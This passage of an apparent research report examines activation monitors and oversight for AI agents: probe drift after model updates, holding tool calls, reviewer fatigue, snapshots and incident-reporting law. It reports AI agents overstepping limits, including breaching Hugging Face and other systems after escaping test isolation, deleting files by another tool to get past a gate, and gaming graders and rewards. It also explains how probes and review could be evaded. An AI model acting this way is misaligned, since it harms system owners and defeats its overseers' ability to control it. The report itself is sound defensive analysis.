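Prompt length can have an even larger effect. One probe design that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of very long ones.

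Unfamiliar tasks cause the same problem for models that control robots. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a common way of setting thresholds met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of test runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new ones. A more cautious method, which abstains when the data can't support the target, did much better on new tasks. Its formal guarantee doesn't cover those tasks, though, because it holds only when new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

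### Updated models

Developers often update their models, which changes the activations that an existing probe reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and ran the unchanged probes on the updated versions. Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, and the others used fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples.

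| | Quantisation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | 0.8–3.3% of tests | 43–54% of tests |
| AUROC ended below 0.70 | None of 840 | About 14% of tests |

Probes for private information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with only 8% for refusal probes. The model usually still represented the concept, but along a different direction. When Duan trained new probes on a sample of the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

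Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same texts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix A that turns the new activations h′ back into approximations of the old ones:

A · h′ ≈ h

The old probe then reads A · h′. In all 111 tests where a probe needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

Other results are mixed on how much accuracy probes lose when a model is fine-tuned. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes lost about 0.08 to 0.10 of AUROC when researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model to refuse requests. Probes that compare each activation with a set of reference examples lost less than 0.05 on average. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes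 trained on the original versions of four model families stayed about as accurate on the fine-tuned versions, although the thresholds needed resetting for each new dataset.

A stable AUROC does not guarantee that the alarm still works. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed through 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while no AUROC changed by more than 0.006.

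False alarms rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the original. In another Mistral update, from one instruction-following version to the next, the share of harmful prompts the monitor caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, although its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who checked only the AUROC would have missed both changes.

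AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, the order stays the same and so does the AUROC. But harmless prompts that would have scored above 1.33 now cross the threshold, so the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 9.2%. If the update instead subtracts 1 from every score, the false alarm rate falls to 0.04%, but the monitor misses more harmful prompts.

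Real updates also change the spread of the scores. In 63 comparisons across nine of the updates, Shire and Kim used the changes in the mean and the spread to calculate the new false-alarm rate. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90% of cases, compared with 73% when they used the mean alone.

After a model is updated, an operator can correct the false-alarm rate without labelling anything new. The operator runs the harmless prompts that set the original threshold through the updated model and chooses a new threshold from their scores. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this, the average false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target, so a 1% limit gave between 0.98% and 1.02%. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones was less reliable. With one way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor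 of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with another it was off by that much in 13 of the 27.

Resetting the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but not necessarily the detection rate. In the first Mistral update, the monitor caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. Training can also make a model's activations mislead a monitor, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. The operator can't measure the detection rate with harmless prompts alone, so they also need to keep labelled harmful cases and run them through every new version of the model.

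## What can be done between the alarm and the action?

After an alarm, the operator's software can stop the agent, hold its next tool call for a check, save the current state so somebody can restore it later, or steer the model's activations. The time available depends on when the alarm sounds.

### How much time each point leaves

| Point | What has already happened | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | The model has read its input but written nothing | All of the reasoning and the reply |
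| During reasoning | The model may have settled on an action | Seconds to minutes |
| Before the tool runs | The model has written the call | As long as the software holds the call |
| After the tool runs | The action has taken effect | None for prevention, some for repair |

An alarm raised at the end of the prompt leaves the most time to intervene but has the least evidence behind it. Raghav's probe predicted well whether an agent was about to leak a secret, but could barely predict whether it would leak one later in the run.

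The time left to intervene during reasoning varies widely. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss took more than six minutes on average to solve each programming problem. In the grid task of Okcu and colleagues, the model's choice settled a median of 523 tokens before it stated its move. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, that leaves about five seconds, enough time for a program to react but not for a person.

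Chat services usually stream a reply, so the user sees each word soon after the model writes it. Software can cut the reply off but can't take back what the user has read. But a gate can hold a tool call before it runs, for a second while a probe finishes scoring or overnight until a person is available.

Once the tool has run, the software can still check the result before the agent reads it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a tool response that shows an unintended effect. In that case, the software returns the agent to its state before the call and compensates for the effect where it can.

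### Stopping or interrupting the agent

Stopping a run can save time if the alarm is right. *Cordon* (2026), which groups an agent's steps into transactions that software can reject, reports that rejecting risky transactions cut the mean task time from 25.55 to 23.64 seconds, because the affected runs ended early. Stopping on a false alarm may spoil a task that would have succeeded.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured both effects. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without interruptions, r the share of those failures that interrupting rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

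p · r − (1 − p) · d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). An agent that usually succeeds has few failures to rescue and many successes to spoil.

A small language model monitored the agent's steps and predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. On a set of factual questions, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without interruptions and at most 38.5% with them. GLM-4.7's success rate did not fall under the best setting. On a simulated household task where Qwen-3-8B succeeded only 5.8% of the time, warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

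Better predictions would not have helped much, since even a perfect monitor, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have raised success rates by just 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents. On the factual questions, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time when left alone, 51% with the monitor, and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions at the first two steps, where the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it.

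Interrupting the reasoning can also backfire. When Wu and colleagues forced models to stop reasoning and answer, some continued reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times as long. When told to hurry, some models stopped reasoning entirely and answered wrongly. New information that arrived late in the reasoning cut accuracy by up to 60%. The tests used mathematics and programming problems without tools, so agents may react differently.

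Interrupting an agent can help when the message contains information the agent lacks. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that three Claude models working on web tasks roughly doubled their success rate as the number of informative messages rose from one to three. But the agents needed those messages to finish the task, whereas an alarm may only signal that something seems wrong.

These studies measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they did harm, and an operator may accept many failed tasks to prevent one disastrous deletion. The results still favour holding a call over interrupting the agent, because if the gate releases a harmless call unchanged after a short delay, the agent receives no message that could disrupt its work.

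### Holding a call for a second model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can send its tool calls to a second model for approval. Fixed rules allow read-only calls and edits to files inside the project. The second model, a classifier, checks all other calls in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

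The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. This means the agent can't persuade it to approve a call, and instructions planted in a web page never reach it. A separate probe scans tool output for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4% of them. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed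 to let it overwrite the project's history.

When the software blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, so a false alarm leads to one retry instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and requests input from a person.

If the agent is allowed to continue, it may reach the same result by another route. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In some, an agent that was not allowed to delete a file with one tool deleted it with a shell command instead. A gate that blocks one command therefore offers little protection unless it also recognises others with the same effect.

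### Holding a call for a person

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of an agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor test 1,053 paid participants, showing each a clearly dangerous command in one request per session. Participants refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The participants' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

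The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours. But developers describe similar habits in their own work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. It was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't.

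Fatigue is only part of the explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones, and 12 of 34 let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

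Another group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Its members saw fewer approval requests, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but when asked about actions they hadn't requested, they still approved 67%. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, and members saw only the actions they had to review under their own rules, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. The results do suggest that fewer approval requests don't automatically lead to more careful decisions.

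The content of an approval request may matter as much as its frequency. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most products show the raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that requests show whether the user could recover from the action. Kang and colleagues' program can supply this information because it works out the steps for reversing a call before the call runs.

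Reviewing a whole plan may also work better than reviewing each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests. But they may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. The calls still need checking after a plan is approved, because an agent can depart from the plan.

### Saving the earlier state

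An alarm that comes after an action can still be useful if the software saves the state before each action. *CoAgent* (2026) builds every tool in three parts. For a command that deletes a database, the first part copies the database's structure and contents, the second runs the command, and the third can restore the copy at any time until the agent's session ends.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less input from the user.

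Snapshots can add little running time. *Planarian* (2026) saves an agent's working environment after every tool call. This added about 1% to the running time on system-administration tasks and less than 3% on DevOps tasks, which involve deploying and running software. Full snapshots added 20% and 59%, respectively. But few systems can undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back changes in only 27, and even fewer could reverse effects outside the agent.

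The agent must not be able to destroy the saved copy. Git keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder, which an agent with access to the project can delete. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) runs the component that saves earlier states in a separate process that the agent can't modify.

Snapshots of local files don't protect a database at a cloud provider, and no snapshot can recall an email, reverse a payment or undo an agent's reading of a password. The software has to intervene before such actions happen. *CoAgent* marks tools for external email and payments as unrecoverable and delays calls to them until other agents' conflicting work is final. YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

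### Steering the model away from an error

Steering could in principle correct the model without stopping it or asking anyone. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical messages. The model had to decide whether each of 400 messages described a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. A panel of physicians judged that 144 of them did.

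Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the first percentage from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. But the first is the share of hazards recognised, while AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous messages above harmless ones. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, at 96% for the probe and 70% for the model's answers.

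Some of that gap may not reflect knowledge. Of the 200 messages written by a physician, 132 were hazardous, compared with only 12 of the 200 taken from real patient records. A probe that could only distinguish these two sources would have an AUROC of about 83%. The researchers also counted a hazard as recognised only if the reply contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". When they accepted more ways of giving the same advice, the model's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%.

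They then tried four ways to turn missed hazards into detections. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its calculations through 33,732 named concepts that a user can adjust. The counts below for Steerling-8B cover only the messages the physician wrote. In the table, "spoiled" means the model recognised a hazard before steering and missed it afterwards.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
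|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off 20 hazard-related concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off 20 random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising 20 hazard features of a sparse autoencoder | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

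On Steerling-8B, the hazard concepts did no better than random ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. The hazard-related setting that worked best switched those concepts off, though one would expect switching them on to help. Editing the autoencoder features changed nothing, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but editing random features also had no effect, so the edit may have been too weak.

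The best method took the difference between the average activations for recognised and missed hazards and added it to the model's activations. At a strength of 10, it raised the number of recognised hazards from 65 to 80 of 144, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength. At a strength of 5, the method had a net gain of 10 and a random direction had a net loss of 6, which suggests a real effect. At a strength of 1, the method corrected five cases and made five others wrong, while a random direction corrected seven and made seven wrong. The researchers built the method's direction from the same 144 cases on which they tested it, which may have inflated the result. The counts cover only hazardous messages, so they don't show how many harmless ones the steered model would have flagged.

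These results come from two small models and one task, in which the models gave advice and used no tools. They don't rule out better steering methods, but an operator couldn't rely on any of the ones tested to prevent an irreversible action. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag cases for human review instead.

### When a hold is worth its cost

Reviewing every call is expensive, and reviewing none is dangerous. Suppose an action is harmful with probability q, given what the monitor reports, and would then cause a loss L that nobody can recover. Letting it run costs q · L on average. Suppose also that holding it costs c, the price of a review, and that the review stops every harmful action and no harmless one. Holding is then cheaper when c < q · L, or

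q > c / L

An operator should therefore hold an action when its probability of harm exceeds the review cost divided by the unrecoverable loss.

For an invented example, suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor detects 93% of harmful actions and flags 5% of harmless ones, and a review costs $2. Bayes' rule gives the probability of harm with and without an alarm:

after an alarm: 0.93 × 0.001 / (0.93 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

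without an alarm: 0.07 × 0.001 / (0.07 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.999) ≈ 0.00007

The last three columns of the table give the average cost per action, including both reviews and losses.

| Unrecoverable loss | Threshold c/L | Hold after an alarm? | Hold without an alarm? | Review none | Review alarms only | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.1 | No | No | $0.02 | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| $2,000 | 0.001 | Yes | No | $2.00 | $0.24 | $2.00 |
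| $200,000 | 0.00001 | Yes | Yes | $200.00 | $14.10 | $2.00 |

The alarm changes the decision only for the $2,000 loss. In general, it matters for losses between about $110 and $27,000. Below that range, even a flagged action isn't worth a $2 review. Above it, the operator should review the action even when the monitor doesn't flag it, because the 7% of harmful actions the monitor misses would cost more than reviewing everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reached a similar result with 125 difficult coding actions. When letting the worst actions through was penalized 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person.

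The weakest assumption is that review works. If a reviewer stops only a share k of the harmful actions, holding is worthwhile when q > c / (k · L). At 13.6%, the share Anthropic's testers caught, the threshold for a $200,000 loss rises to about 0.00007, and reviewing unflagged actions barely pays for itself. At 5%, the share they caught late in a session, the $2 review costs more than it saves on those actions, and slightly more than it saves on a flagged $2,000 action. At 89%, the classifier's rate on the same commands, all the decisions in the table stay the same.

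The formula also treats each review as independent, although one review may make the next less careful. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 checks and then gets steadily worse. Sending this reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions let 42% through. These figures depend on the assumed fatigue and were not measured in real people. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects such attacks.

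The operator also has to estimate the probability of harm, which differs between kinds of action, and the monitor's error rates on single calls of the kind in question. If reviewers sometimes block harmless actions, the lost work adds to c. A company should hold actions at lower probabilities than the formula suggests if a single loss could bankrupt it, because it can't count on losses averaging out.

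An operator can also reduce L. If a tested snapshot means that losing a $200,000 database costs only $20 in restoration work, the threshold rises from 0.00001 to 0.1. The agent could then delete the database without a review even after an alarm, provided somebody would notice a mistaken deletion while the snapshot still exists.

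## Who must watch, who may stop the model, and what do the rules require?

Holding a risky action works only if somebody is running a monitor and has the authority to stop the agent when the monitor raises an alarm. This oversight failed several times in 2026 inside the companies that build the strongest models, and their own reports on the failures are the best evidence of how it works in practice.

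### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several occasions when its staff noticed something wrong.

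| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incidents were not aware of the message board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity, which responders traced to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
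| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert reported unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests and investigating |

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, and told Hugging Face that day and the public a day later. According to a Reuters investigation that Paganini (2026) summarises, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI already knew about it by the time OpenAI noticed.

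OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the monitoring the company had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Paging someone would also have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test. On 27 June the responders correctly identified the source of the activity and let it continue.

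OpenAI's customers had more protection than its own researchers. In later experiments, ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also replayed some of the recorded runs through auto-review, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks risky tool calls. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

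### Finding out months later

In another case, notice took much longer to reach the people affected. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government learned of the breach in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

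Prompt notice matters because only the owner of a system can take some of the steps that limit the damage, and the owner can't start until somebody tells them. These steps include cancelling exposed passwords, restoring a saved copy before it expires, and warning the people whose records an outsider has read.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company was testing the models, and a mistake in its set-up had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents only after it began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to a letter to Anthropic published by the office of US Rep. Casar, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months.

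Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Testing the models before release had not revealed the problem either. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic concedes that its audits did not reveal misalignment this severe.

A safeguard can also be missing for a long time where nobody thinks to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Gaps like this lower a monitor's overall detection rate. If it catches 93% of the harmful tasks it checks but checks only half of them, it catches about 47% overall.

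### What the companies changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. The activation classifiers that OpenAI announced in August run alongside this monitoring.

The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the responders can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. Under the new rule, a similar alert would have led to a pause if the system had rated it severe. OpenAI is also specifying who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart, and is building software to end a test if nobody answers the page.

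This default is practical only if severe alerts are rare or quick to dismiss. If most are false, as is likely when harm is rare and the monitor is sensitive, responders will either halt a lot of legitimate work or get used to dismissing alerts. Something like the second outcome has already happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

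To stop its research models, OpenAI built a central system that tracks every job in which they produce output. *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, so an agent can't gain time by disabling it.

The 35 seconds start only after somebody decides to stop the model. If OpenAI takes the full 30 minutes it allows for issuing an alert, and the responders take their full 30 minutes to judge it, the model stops just over an hour after the system first detected the activity. In OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face's internal data was first exposed three minutes after the step that caused the exposure. Even in 35 seconds, an agent that writes 100 tokens a second can write 3,500, enough for several tool calls.

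Anthropic's new control for its internal tests of hacking ability acts sooner, using a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of the test environment or for internet access that shouldn't be there. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the classifier reads text or activations. For an irreversible action, when the check runs matters more than what it reads, because the person alerted reviews an action that hasn't happened yet.

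Some outside organisations test Anthropic's models without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic also asks them to monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. It resumed such tests only with these practices in place.

OpenAI has also added earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out controls for each stage of a model's life, with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it is difficult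 to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in these industries.

An activation monitor could supply evidence for a safety case if the developer reported the monitor's detection rate, false-alarm rate per task, share of work covered and time from alarm to halt. But under these controls, the company that wants to continue training also judges whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI's internal safety group advises the company's leadership, and a committee of its foundation's board provides oversight, but neither is independent in the way a regulator would be.

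### Should developers train against their monitors?

A developer whose monitor detects cheating during training could lower the model's reward each time. Anthropic deliberately avoided this when it adapted its new classifier for reinforcement learning, and changed the design so that models would have no incentive to evade the classifier, though it doesn't explain how. In its account of its monitoring, OpenAI also treats this incentive as a problem to design around.

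A small invented example shows the danger. Suppose a model can cheat in two ways, each worth a reward of 1, and a monitor detects the first way 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Honest work succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. If every alarm cuts the reward to zero, the average rewards become

first way: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

second way: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Training now steers the model away from the first way of cheating and towards the second, which earns more reward than honest work and which the monitor usually misses. Leaving flagged runs out of the training data without penalising them has a similar but milder effect. Of 100 runs of each kind, the model would still learn from 10 of the first and 90 of the second.

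If the monitor reads activations, the model could cheat in the second way without changing its behavior, by representing the same action along a direction that the probe doesn't read. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites work by Bailey and colleagues that drove a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed either access to the probe or control over training. Training against a probe provides that control.

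The argument for using the signal anyway is that unpunished cheating gets rewarded. OpenAI found that models received positive reward for probing their surroundings in unintended ways, and that this behaviour increased over one of the training runs used to produce the model that did most of the hacking. People can repair only so many faulty tasks, whereas a penalty applies to every run. OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for stopping safely when a task is impossible. These graders can also be fooled, but a developer that keeps its activation monitor out of the reward still has a separate way to check the graders.

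Developers can also respond to an alarm by changing the training instead of the reward. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed a model writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. It discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier saved version and changed the tasks before continuing. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. During that month it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned them to training only once they were fixed. In the example above, repairing the task removes the reward for both ways of cheating, including the one the monitor rarely detects.

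For the same reason, Anthropic tries never to train on the chain of thought that models write, since this could teach them to hide their real reasoning. But it found that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident. A policy of keeping monitors out of training therefore needs technical checks, because a configuration error can break it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most explicit rule on stopping a system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement is hard for agents to meet, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse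 state than before.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiments on approval requests suggest that awareness may not be enough, because people let through most of the dangerous or unrequested actions. The article's requirement closest to a model's internals is that people can interpret the system's output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. It doesn't require a provider to build such tools or read activations.

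The article covers only high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or for running critical infrastructure. A general coding agent that deletes a company's backups would usually fall outside it. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

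Separate rules require developers of the most capable models to report incidents:

| Rule | Status | Events that a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, including injuries from loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring |
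| AI Kill Switch Act | US federal bill from July 2026 | A short list of severe events: at least ten deaths, damage of $100 million, interference with an order to shut down, a model concealing what it can do or has done from its monitors, or a loss of control |

The EU requires incident reports without undue delay. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to TensorFeed, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

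Probably none of these rules would have required a report on the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU rules may not cover the internal research model that carried out most of the breach. The EU duties apply to models a company places on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release this one.

California's clause on deception applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to mislead the software that graded them, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead people. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the federal bill exempts events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is where this breach began. Ordinary laws on computer crime and data breaches may still apply.

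SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, and the framework covers internal models in some cases because of this requirement. A developer could cite an activation monitor as one of its measures, but it could also rely on text monitors or isolation.

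The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when ordered by the Secretary of Homeland Security. Three broader federal proposals were pending in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to third parties.

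Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the main model was still in research. Evaluators inside the company might have seen the warnings in May and June. Liability would give a developer a financial reason to install whatever monitor works best, without legislators having to specify one.

The laws in force and the main provisions of the federal proposals regulate outcomes, evaluations, reports and the human power to intervene. None of them requires anyone to monitor activations. One good argument for leaving the technique open is that a rule requiring only an activation monitor would accept Gao's probe, which caught nothing at its 5% threshold despite a high AUROC. A regulator could instead require measured results, such as how many planted test cases the whole system catches, what share of the work it covers, and how long it takes to stop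 the agent.

Such a rule could use the definition of monitorability in AISI's *Technical primer* (2026): the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. Activations can be part of that evidence, but only for people who have access to them.

### Who has access to the activations

When a customer uses a model through an interface, the model runs on the provider's computers and the customer receives only text, so only the provider can install an activation monitor. The customer can still run a text monitor and hold tool calls until they pass a check.

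As a partial substitute, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same input and reading its activations. He calls this a proxy. The smaller model has different weights, so its activations may show that a request looks dangerous, but they can't show which action the larger model has selected.

Under this arrangement, only the provider can see the activations, but it may not know whether the customer has authorised an agent to delete a particular directory. A good alarm needs both pieces of information. The provider could combine them by sending a risk score with each tool call and letting the customer choose the threshold for holding the call. But an attacker with an account would also receive the scores, and could keep rewording a request until the score fell.

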